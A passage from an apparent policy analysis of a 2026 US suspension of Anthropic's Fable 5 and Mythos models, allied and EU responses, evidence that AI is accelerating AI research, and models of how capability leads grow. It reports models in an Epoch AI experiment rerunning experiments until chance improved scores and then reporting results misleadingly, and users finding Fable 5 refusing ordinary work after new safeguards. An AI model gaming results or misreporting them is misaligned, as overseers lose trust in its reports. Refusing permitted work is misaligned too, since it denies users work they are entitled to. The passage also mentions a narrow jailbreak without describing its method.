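Anthropic responded the same night with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the jailbreak as narrow and said it essentially involved asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak.

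Anthropic conceded that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive to find, and to detect misuse quickly. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product, every frontier developer would have to stop releasing new models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be set out in law, transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

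Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by stressing how dangerous Mythos was. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote on X that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of its models.

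In April, Anthropic called Mythos too dangerous for general release, and in June it played down the jailbreak. These positions do not necessarily conflict, because Mythos could be dangerous without safeguards even if this jailbreak unlocked very little of what the model could do. The government published no evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic believed.

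#### The terms of the return

Anthropic executives met Commerce Department officials in Washington on Monday 15 June but did not get the order lifted. On 26 June the government let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Four days later Lutnick announced that neither model needed an export licence any longer. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

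The company also added safeguards that passed some cybersecurity questions to the weaker Opus 4.8, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused ordinary work. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear how these changes addressed the concern about foreign nationals.

### How much other countries lost

The order did much less damage to other countries than its wording suggested. Foreign customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, so they went back to the tools they had used the week before. They could still use GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model that is free to download. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter calling Anthropic's models only an incremental advance over such rivals, though the signers had some reason to play down what the models could do because they wanted the order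 lifted.

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work and lost it without warning. Few of them can have depended on it heavily after three days of access. The loss of Mythos mattered more, because the foreign institutions that had just gained access wanted to use it to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

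American customers lost the models too. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, the US government reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, and had not meant to single out Britain or Europe. For the first two weeks, the order therefore gave American companies no advantage over foreign ones, although Anthropic engineers were reportedly already helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign targets.

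The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, were all American. On 1 July Anthropic was still working with the US government on access for international partners, so their interruption lasted longer than 18 days. In the week of 26 June, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. For a few days, most people outside the United States could use neither company's newest models.

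None of this amounted to a lasting power shift. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the ratio between a leader and a follower would grow by only about 5 percent in 18 days. A ban lasting years, like Britain's exclusion under the McMahon Act, could have had a much larger effect if American agencies and companies had kept using and improving the models.

The short duration also limits what anyone can infer from the governments' behaviour. Within days of the order, insiders expected Trump to lift it for all countries, according to The Next Web. A finance minister who expected the models back by July had little reason to spend billions to replace them, so the lack of emergency spending in June does not show how governments would respond to a permanent loss. Their decisions in the following months are better evidence, because by then governments knew they could lose access again. Kessler told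 Congress that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Allied diplomacy

The table counts days from the order.

| Response | Days |
|---|---|
| British officials lobby the White House for an exemption | 1–2 |
| President Macron leads talks on access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit | 5 |
| The press reports talks between the EU and the White House | 13 |
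| The European Commission publishes a plan on AI and cybersecurity | 25 |
| Germany's innovation agency picks ten AI teams, on a timetable set before the order | 35 |
| The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is still going through the legislative process | 159 |

Britain was the first to ask, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government lobbied for access over the weekend after the order. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. The Next Web and City AM both relied on that anonymous remark, so it may not have been the US government's formal reply, but no exemption followed. Administration officials were already suggesting that any relaxation would apply to all countries, as it did when it came on 30 June.

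The order came just before a G7 summit in Évian, France. On 17 June Macron led talks there with other leaders and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. They discussed supplying the most advanced models abroad through approved organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown with the 2008 financial crisis and warned against relying on a single provider for critical infrastructure.

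The EU negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could no longer grant it access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and NATO among the bodies that the order cut off. The article also describes ENISA as still negotiating for access a few days before the order, so the agency may never have used the model.

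On access to these models, the US government had become a veto player in other countries' AI policy. Their ministers could decide within hours that they wanted the models back, but only the US government could restore access. By the end of June, Trump had met Anthropic's chief executive at the summit and later said that he no longer saw the company as a threat to national security. Allied pressure may have helped to change his mind, but Anthropic was also negotiating its own terms and American security experts were lobbying for the same result. American organisations got Mythos 5 back before any ally did, which suggests that allied requests were not the main reason.

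Even if the trusted-partners idea had succeeded, the approved countries would still have depended on American consent. The idea might also have split the allies, since each would have had a reason to seek a place on the list instead of joining a common response. Seeking a place is closer to bandwagoning than to balancing, although a government can do both by using American models while funding its own.

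### Programmes that governments had already begun

After the order, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, pointed out that nobody in Britain could now use the world's most advanced AI and wanted the country to have more AI of its own, City AM reports. French leaders also responded to the order, urging their government to speed up its support for Mistral, a Paris company that develops large models. But governments had decided on many of the programmes that seemed to meet these demands before the order.

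| Government | Programme | Size | Decided or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Computing for AI | C$2 billion | April 2024 budget |
| EU | AI "gigafactories", very large data centres | €20 billion planned | February 2025 |
| Germany | Competition to create new AI laboratories | €125 million | December 2025 |
| Japan | Domestic AI models and related work | about ¥390 billion in the draft budget | December 2025 |
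| EU | Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5 percent of EU supercomputing capacity for a year | February 2026 |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million | Before the June order |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Some cover several years, some pay for computers and others for companies, and the EU's gigafactory figure depends on money still to be raised. But they show that several governments were worried about depending on American AI well before June. In that sense their recognition lag was negative, like Eisenhower's before Sputnik. The sums were small, however, and the results were years away.

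#### Germany's competition

Germany's programme was under way before the order and was not a reaction to it, although its organisers chose the teams five weeks afterwards. SPRIND, a federal agency that funds risky inventions, announced the competition on 3 December 2025, more than six months before the cut-off. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* gave 1 June as the closing date for applications and 24 and 25 June for the pitches. The pitches fell during the shutdown, but the timetable and budget had been set before it.

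SPRIND (2026) announced the ten teams on 17 July: three from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. According to SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI*, the teams are funded in three stages over 24 months, and a jury eliminates some of them after each of the first two stages.

| Stage | Teams, at most | Each, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3 million | €30 million |
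| 2 | 6 | €8 million | €48 million |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5 million | €46.5 million |

Funding for the stages adds up to €124.5 million, almost exactly the announced budget. A team that passes every stage would receive €26.5 million, which is very little for a company that hopes to compete with Anthropic, which investors had recently valued at $965 billion. The budget for the whole competition is not much more than the value of the free Mythos Preview use that Anthropic had promised its partners in April.

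SPRIND knows this and tells applicants not to copy existing models. It wants new designs or training methods that could overtake them, since a small team with a better idea might need much less computing power. If no such idea emerges, the money is too small to matter. The agency expects to name up to three winners in autumn 2028, and each should then be able to raise about €1 billion, according to Bayern Innovativ's *SPRIND has published details of the Next Frontier AI initiative* (2026). By then, at the illustrative rates, the ratio between the leader and the follower would have grown more than tenfold since the June order, and the winners would still have to build something with the €1 billion.

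#### The EU's model competition

The European Commission opened its own competition in February 2026. The single winner would get time on European public supercomputers to train an open model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). By early July the Commission had chosen a consortium called EUROPA, whose model is to cover all 24 official EU languages.

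The prize is computing time, so the winner can start without waiting for a new data centre. But it is limited to 2.5 percent of the network's capacity, which many other users share. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said in June that Europe had roughly 5 percent of the world's computing capacity (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*). He blamed Europe's weak position on a lack of computing power, capital and energy, and thought relaxing regulation would not solve the energy problem.

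### The Commission's July plan

The European Commission's clearest response after the order was its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which it adopted on 7 July and sent the next day to the Council, where the member governments meet. Staff had probably begun work on the plan before 12 June, since much of it deals with the flaws that models like Mythos can find. But it also warns that without its own computing power and models, Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can "suddenly switch off".

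The Commission promised that by the end of 2026 it would publish a guide on access to foreign models. The guide would include criteria for which European organisations should get models with advanced hacking abilities, and steps for EU bodies to take if a company or a foreign government withdraws them. It would create no new obligations for AI companies. The Commission also planned to consider buying access jointly with member governments. Joint buying might get better terms, but it would not have helped in June, because Anthropic was not allowed to sell.

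The same limit applies to the EU's main AI law, the AI Act. From August 2026 it let the Commission fine a model's developer, demand access to the model for evaluation, or have it withdrawn from the European market. These powers are useful against a company that releases a dangerous model in Europe, but they do not oblige the US government to let a company supply Europe.

The Commission also wanted Europe to assess new models itself. It noted that most of the leading organisations that test models before release were outside the EU, and planned to support a European testing centre in 2027. Until then, EU officials may have to rely on British or American testers to learn how dangerous a new model is, as many governments did in April. The EU's recognition lag therefore depends partly on a testing centre that it still has to build.

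The plan contained little new money. It included €200 million of EU research funding for AI in cybersecurity up to the end of the current long-term budget, but much of this was for projects already planned. The EU's innovation fund was also to invest €100 million in defence technology firms by the end of 2026, including some in AI and cybersecurity. The Commission estimated that building European frontier models would take "hundreds of billions of euro", most of which would have to come from private investors.

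To attract them, the Commission hoped to create a public fund that would invest alongside private money. It had begun consulting governments and the European Investment Bank on 3 June, nine days before the order, and was still doing so in July. The gigafactories, announced seventeen months earlier, did not yet exist. Even this modest progress put the EU ahead of some governments. In late October Winter-Levy and his colleagues wrote that many of the middle powers they were advising, meaning states with real economic or diplomatic weight other than the United States and China, had "yet to make serious moves of any kind".

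### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission also proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June, part of a package to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had recommended such a law in a 2024 report to the Commission. The June order gave the bill's supporters a new argument but did not prompt the proposal.

The bill would create zones where developers could get permits for data centres more easily. It would also have member states assess the risk of relying on foreign cloud companies and set common rules for public bodies that buy their services. Frontier AI projects would count as priorities and receive a share of the EU's public computing power. The bill aims to triple Europe's data-centre capacity in five to seven years, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

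The Parliament and the Council must both agree to the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act before it becomes law. On 11 November members of the Parliament were still arguing for their aims, which included more European control over essential technology and help for European firms, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). A week later, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the bill as in progress, five and a half months after the Commission proposed it. Several European organisations supported the bill, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, called it discriminatory and worried about losing access to the European market.

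Some critics in Europe thought the bill would change too little. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public bodies move to European suppliers. The rules treat dependence on foreign companies mainly as an information security problem. The strictest requirements would apply only where a service helps to preserve public order, and few public services would meet that test.

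Even a stronger law would take years to affect which AI models Europeans could use if Washington issued another order. If the five to seven years run from the June proposal, Europe would reach its goal of tripling data centre capacity sometime between 2031 and 2033. Developers would then still need chips and electricity for the new data centres, and a competitive model to run in them.

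## How fast an AI lead could grow compared with how fast governments respond

One country's AI lead could widen within months if AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI. Human researchers still choose most of the ideas to test and judge the results. If an AI system does part of that work, its successor arrives sooner and does a larger part, which shortens the wait for the next one. A developer that reached this point first would pull away from rivals that still depended on people, until they could copy its methods or models. AI researchers call this feedback recursive self-improvement, and a very rapid version an intelligence explosion.

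The feedback can also fade. Easy discoveries run out, and a researcher who works ten times faster still has to wait for the chips to finish an experiment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), expressed the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of improvement = effort applied / difficulty of further improvement

AI that helps to develop AI raises the top of the fraction. Progress accelerates only if the top grows faster than the bottom.

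Bostrom used the word "takeoff" for the transition from AI about as capable as a human to AI far more capable than any human, and he distinguished three possible speeds for it.

| Takeoff | Duration | What governments have time for |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing, so the outcome depends on earlier preparations |
| Moderate | Months or years | Using existing institutions and systems, but hardly designing new ones |
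| Slow | Decades or centuries | Testing policies, training experts and building new institutions |

Laws like the British emergency law of 1940 and the pandemic laws of 2020 could be passed in time in a moderate takeoff, because officials mostly extended laws and plans they already had. Construction might take too long, depending on the length of the takeoff. Bostrom would call both a four-year and an eight-month takeoff moderate. The *Lexington* joined the American fleet 31 months after Congress authorised its programme, which would be soon enough in the four-year takeoff but far too late in the eight-month one.

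Takeoff speed also affects how many developers go through takeoff at the same time. Bostrom expected the leading project to be between a few months and a few years ahead of the next. The leader would therefore probably finish a fast takeoff before anyone else had started, while several countries would go through a slow one together.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which let outside researchers study its internal data. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined its benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and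 use of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, its models' scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

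The estimate fell to 1.4 when the researchers included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Other companies' progress matters here because a speed-up that every developer shares does not widen anyone's lead.

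#### What a doubled pace implies

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

Treat a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the software. The growth rate of capability is then the sum of two growth rates, g for software and h for computing power. To double the total without any extra growth in computing power, software growth has to rise from g to 2g + h, which is an increase by a factor of

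2 + h/g

The factor is 3 if software and computing power had contributed equally before, and 2.5 if software had contributed two-thirds. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes for simplicity that labour and experiments matter equally, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling software progress then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so she raises her estimate of the speed-up in labour to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

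The answer is sensitive to the square-root assumption. If labour counted for two-thirds of software progress instead of half, tripling that progress would need only about five times as much labour. The staff's estimate supports a high figure, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

#### Forecasts for 2027

Five days after the METR study appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. Unless developers deliberately slow down, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which roughly means AI that a company would dismiss all its human researchers to keep. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

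| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only runs of the group's older model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods rely on data from a single company. The group also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Even with the most aggressive settings, its older model gave a less than 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026.

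The group's earlier forecast was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. More recently, the group has been too slow. Its forecast has moved by years within months, which makes it a poor basis for a date, though it may be a good reason to prepare for an early one.

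If the new forecast is right, ordinary budgeting would be too slow. The American defence budget for fiscal 2026 took at least 28 months from the usual start of planning to a signed law. At that pace, an official who began planning in December 2026 would have the money in about April 2029, more than a year after the forecast date.

### Evidence that people still set the pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in AI development. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

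In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have meant any use of AI in building AI, which can be important without speeding up overall progress. The laboratory's progress may also have changed after the October report. A foreign official who read both that report and Kavukcuoglu's statement would have had trouble telling which explanation was correct.

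AI has also done poorly at inventing methods by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent training technique that two models had never seen, in which an AI system learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but no internet access, and asked it to invent a technique at least as good.

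OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Sol appeared to have copied earlier methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then reported their results misleadingly. Newer models that had probably seen the technique in training did better but still could not fully match it. However, Owen and Bye tested only one technique, and they call recent progress exceptionally fast.

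Anthropic could still be moving twice as fast, because its researchers can choose the ideas, have AI do the coding and run the experiments, and check the results. The model in Epoch's test worked alone, with no researchers to choose ideas or check its results. A lead could therefore widen well before AI can replace a research team.

METR's other measurements show a similar split between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of tasks frontier models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, had been doubling every four months. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the tests to more open-ended work, and the models struggled. Newsroom America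 reports that the models designed new evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful.

| METR's measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, examined before release | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to automate AI research fully |
| People optimising a training script with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 | Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result |

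The first result comes from METR (2026). The second comes from a small trial, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that randomly assigned models to participants. The trial's speed-up of 1.8 is for one task with an obvious score, so it may be far from typical of research.

The four-month figure also has statistical problems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that each doubling of task length does not always represent the same improvement in AI.

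*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's tests with data on work inside AI companies. The test-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80 percent of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real work is messier than a benchmark, but a factor of 33 is only about five doublings. At one doubling every four months, real work would reach the benchmark's present level in about twenty months. Naam's stronger objection is that OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October 2026. If that continues, the gap between tests and practice will keep growing.

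### When an early lead lasts

Historically, rivals have tended to invest, imitate and catch up with the country that first used a new technology. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when AI might be an exception. His study for RAND, an American research organisation, models two competing economies after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do.

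The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, extent of AI use, and hardware, and some versions also track a separate gap in capital. Better AI gets used more widely, the developer learns from that use how to improve it, and the income pays for more data centres. Copying and slow construction work against this. Sytsma varied how quickly investment could grow and how tightly hardware limited the use of AI, and then ran thousands of simulations with widely different assumptions.

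In some simulations, copying and slow investment wore down the early lead. In others, the feedback was strong enough to turn even a modest lead into extreme dominance. Sytsma calls this second condition a decisive economic advantage, and it does not require the lead to reach any particular size.

A simpler example shows why a lead can either grow large or nearly disappear, with little in between. Suppose the leader is 10 points ahead. Feedback adds 50 percent to the gap each year and copying removes 30 percent, so the gap grows by 20 percent a year and reaches about 62 points after ten years. If the two percentages were swapped, the gap would shrink by 20 percent a year and fall to about 1 point. Whether the gap grows or shrinks depends on which force is stronger, not on the size of the initial lead.

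The example also shows why acting early helps. A programme that closes 5 points would halve the gap today, but after five years of growth the gap would be about 25 points and the same programme would close only a fifth of it. In either case the gap would start to grow again unless the programme also changed the yearly rates. In Sytsma's simulations, too, the follower got a much better return from intervening while the gap was small. He warns that the time for action may be shorter than a normal policy cycle.

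An intelligence explosion could lead to lasting dominance, and the follower could do little once it was under way. Wide use of AI and reinvestment could also lead to dominance without recursive self-improvement, but more slowly, which left the follower more room to delay or avoid it. A government that watched only for an intelligence explosion might therefore miss the danger it had the best chance of preventing.

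The model describes mechanisms but does not predict dates. It assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and run reliably, and it leaves out accidents, misuse and loss of control. In a real economy, people would keep doing some work for longer, which would probably weaken the feedback. The model also holds rates constant, although a frightened government may change its savings or trade policy.

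### The Chinese lag and the value of copying

China is the country most likely to contest an American lead, but the size of the gap is uncertain because both countries' developers can keep their best systems private. The leading open models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model scored about the same on cybersecurity tests in October 2026 as the top closed models had six or seven months earlier.

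That lag is only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. It covers a single field and compares open models with closed ones, so either China or the United States might have a stronger system that it hasn't released. A country that has a model also needs chips to run it on a large scale.

A follower that always stays the same number of months behind is growing at the same rate as the leader. If capability doubles every four months, a lag of six and a half months means that the leader's AI is about 3 times as capable:

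2^(6.5/4) ≈ 3.1

The ratio stays the same as long as the doubling time does. But if progress everywhere accelerated to a doubling every two months and the lag remained six and a half months, the ratio would rise to 2^(6.5/2), or about 9.5. A country could stay the same number of months behind while its relative position became much worse.

Open models help middle powers as well as China. A government that loses access to an American model can run a Chinese one on its own computers, as some of Anthropic's foreign customers could in June 2026. It would start several months behind the leader instead of several years. But it would depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish their models, which they have no obligation to do.

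Rivals could also copy by stealing. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that there might never be a large gap if a follower could steal models far into an intelligence explosion. But he adds that China has less computing power, so it might fall behind even with identical models. The Soviet Union stole the design of the American bomb but still needed four years to make the plutonium and test its own, and chips could be a similar bottleneck.

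### From better AI to usable power

An AI lead gives a state more power over its rivals only when the state puts it to use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the risk of a sudden power shift seriously, but they cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Armed forces then have to learn to use the result.

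Those steps take years for large weapons. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that major American weapons programmes were expected to take almost twelve years on average to deliver a first usable version. AI might shorten the design work considerably, but it would speed up testing, factory construction and crew training less, at least until it could also run machines that do physical work.

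Software can reach users much sooner than new ships and aircraft can. Anthropic engineers were reportedly already helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos against foreign targets in June 2026, about two months after the company announced the first version. An AI lead would therefore probably show first in espionage and cyberattacks, and much later in ships and aircraft. That would leave other governments little time to protect their networks, including those they would use to organise the rest of their response, but more time to answer a conventional military threat.

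Nuclear weapons may limit what whoever leads in AI could demand. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. Officials can keep the systems that control the weapons off outside networks, and an attack that disabled most of the arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

Experts disagree about how durable the protection from nuclear deterrence is. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. The leading state would need to be almost certain of success before attacking, since a few surviving missiles could destroy its cities. But a rival that feared losing its deterrent might launch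 sooner in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

The threat of nuclear retaliation protects against some dangers much better than others. A country would be very unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a stolen database or a lost export market, so the threat offers little protection against the economic dominance in Sytsma's model. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Canada rely on an American promise to defend them, but that promise would not help them resist American pressure if the United States had the AI lead.

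### Would other governments notice?

In 1949 the United States detected a secret Soviet test because the explosion left radioactive dust in the air. Training a powerful AI system leaves no comparable trace. Large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity, but outside observers cannot see how capable the models inside are. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

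Public models can also give a false impression of the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding Anthropic's internal models made the single-jump explanation much less plausible, and recent additions raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

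Weeks can pass before outsiders learn of a model. METR had recorded its observations about Mythos 5.2 by 23 September 2026, but its summary did not appear until 9 November, 47 days later. Anthropic's own staff had known about the model for longer. Before the summary appeared, other governments could have learned of the model only through private briefings or spying.

Before the assessment of its progress appeared, the company also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reports that the company described the cuts as aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable commercial concern, and the details might well have helped competitors catch up, but the cuts left officials abroad with a conclusion they could not check. Mowshowitz wanted Congress to subpoena the full report, which no foreign parliament could do.

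Company statements can be accurate and still give outsiders the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August 2026. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also described a factor above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That opinion became public on 5 November, almost four months after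 15 July.

METR published its estimate about thirteen months after the faster trend began in October 2025. That gap probably overstates the recognition lag, since factors other than AI influenced the early acceleration and nobody can identify a new trend from its first few points. Specialists were also slow to recognize the change. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz. Finance ministers and legislators would normally learn of such a change after specialists did.

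Delaney gives reasons to think that China, at least, would notice an approaching American superintelligence. China has capable intelligence services and a strong interest in watching American laboratories, which probably cannot keep it out. AI progress has also been fairly steady, and a takeoff lasting months or years would produce signs along the way. Delaney thinks a takeoff too fast to notice is possible but would require a surprising breakthrough.

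Delaney also gives reasons for doubt. Scepticism that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States, so officials might receive accurate reports and dismiss them. Predicting how a new technology will affect the balance of power is harder than stealing its plans. There may also be no single event that obviously requires a response, because computing power and automation increase gradually. Delaney's personal estimate is a probability of about 70 percent that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. That figure includes doubts about whether the expectation would be correct.

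His argument that governments would notice a lead in time applies poorly to middle powers. Few can match China's espionage, and in April 2026 most had to rely on Anthropic and the British to learn what Mythos could do. American officials may warn them, but could have reasons to delay or soften those warnings if the United States were the country pulling ahead. Even a government that notices in time has to choose a response, and some options, such as sabotage, risk war.

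### The cost of 2, 30 and 48 months

The formula introduced earlier, 2^(L/A − L/B), shows how much a delay of L months could matter. With illustrative doubling times of A = 4 months for the leader and B = 8 months for the follower, the exponent is L/8.

| Delay | Comparable past delay | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Congress's debate on Lend-Lease | 1.2 times |
| 30 months | The *Lexington*, from law to commissioning (31 months) | 13 times |
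| 48 months | The first Soviet bomb, from decision to test | 64 times |

Each month of delay raises the ratio by about 9 percent, whether legislators, contract lawyers or builders cause it. Avoiding a budget process as long as the American one of 2025 and 2026 would cut the 30 months to 21 and reduce the increase from 13-fold to about 6-fold. Saving one month in parliament would reduce it only to 12-fold.

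These results depend mostly on the assumed difference between the two growth rates. The four-month doubling time matches METR's trend in task length, but task length is not the same as capability, let alone power. The follower's eight-month doubling time is not based on any measurement. It represents a scenario in which two countries progressed equally fast until AI doubled the pace of only one.

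METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's acceleration gives a sense of how sensitive the answer is to the leader's speed. If the follower still doubles every 8 months and the leader progresses s times as fast, the ratio of leader to follower grows by a factor of 2^(L(s − 1)/8) over L months.

| Leader's pace relative to the follower's | Leader's doubling time | After 2 months | After 30 months | After 48 months |
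|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 8 months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.3 times | 6.2 months | 1.05 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 2 times | 4 months | 1.2 | 13 | 64 |
| 3 times | 2.7 months | 1.4 | 181 | 4,096 |

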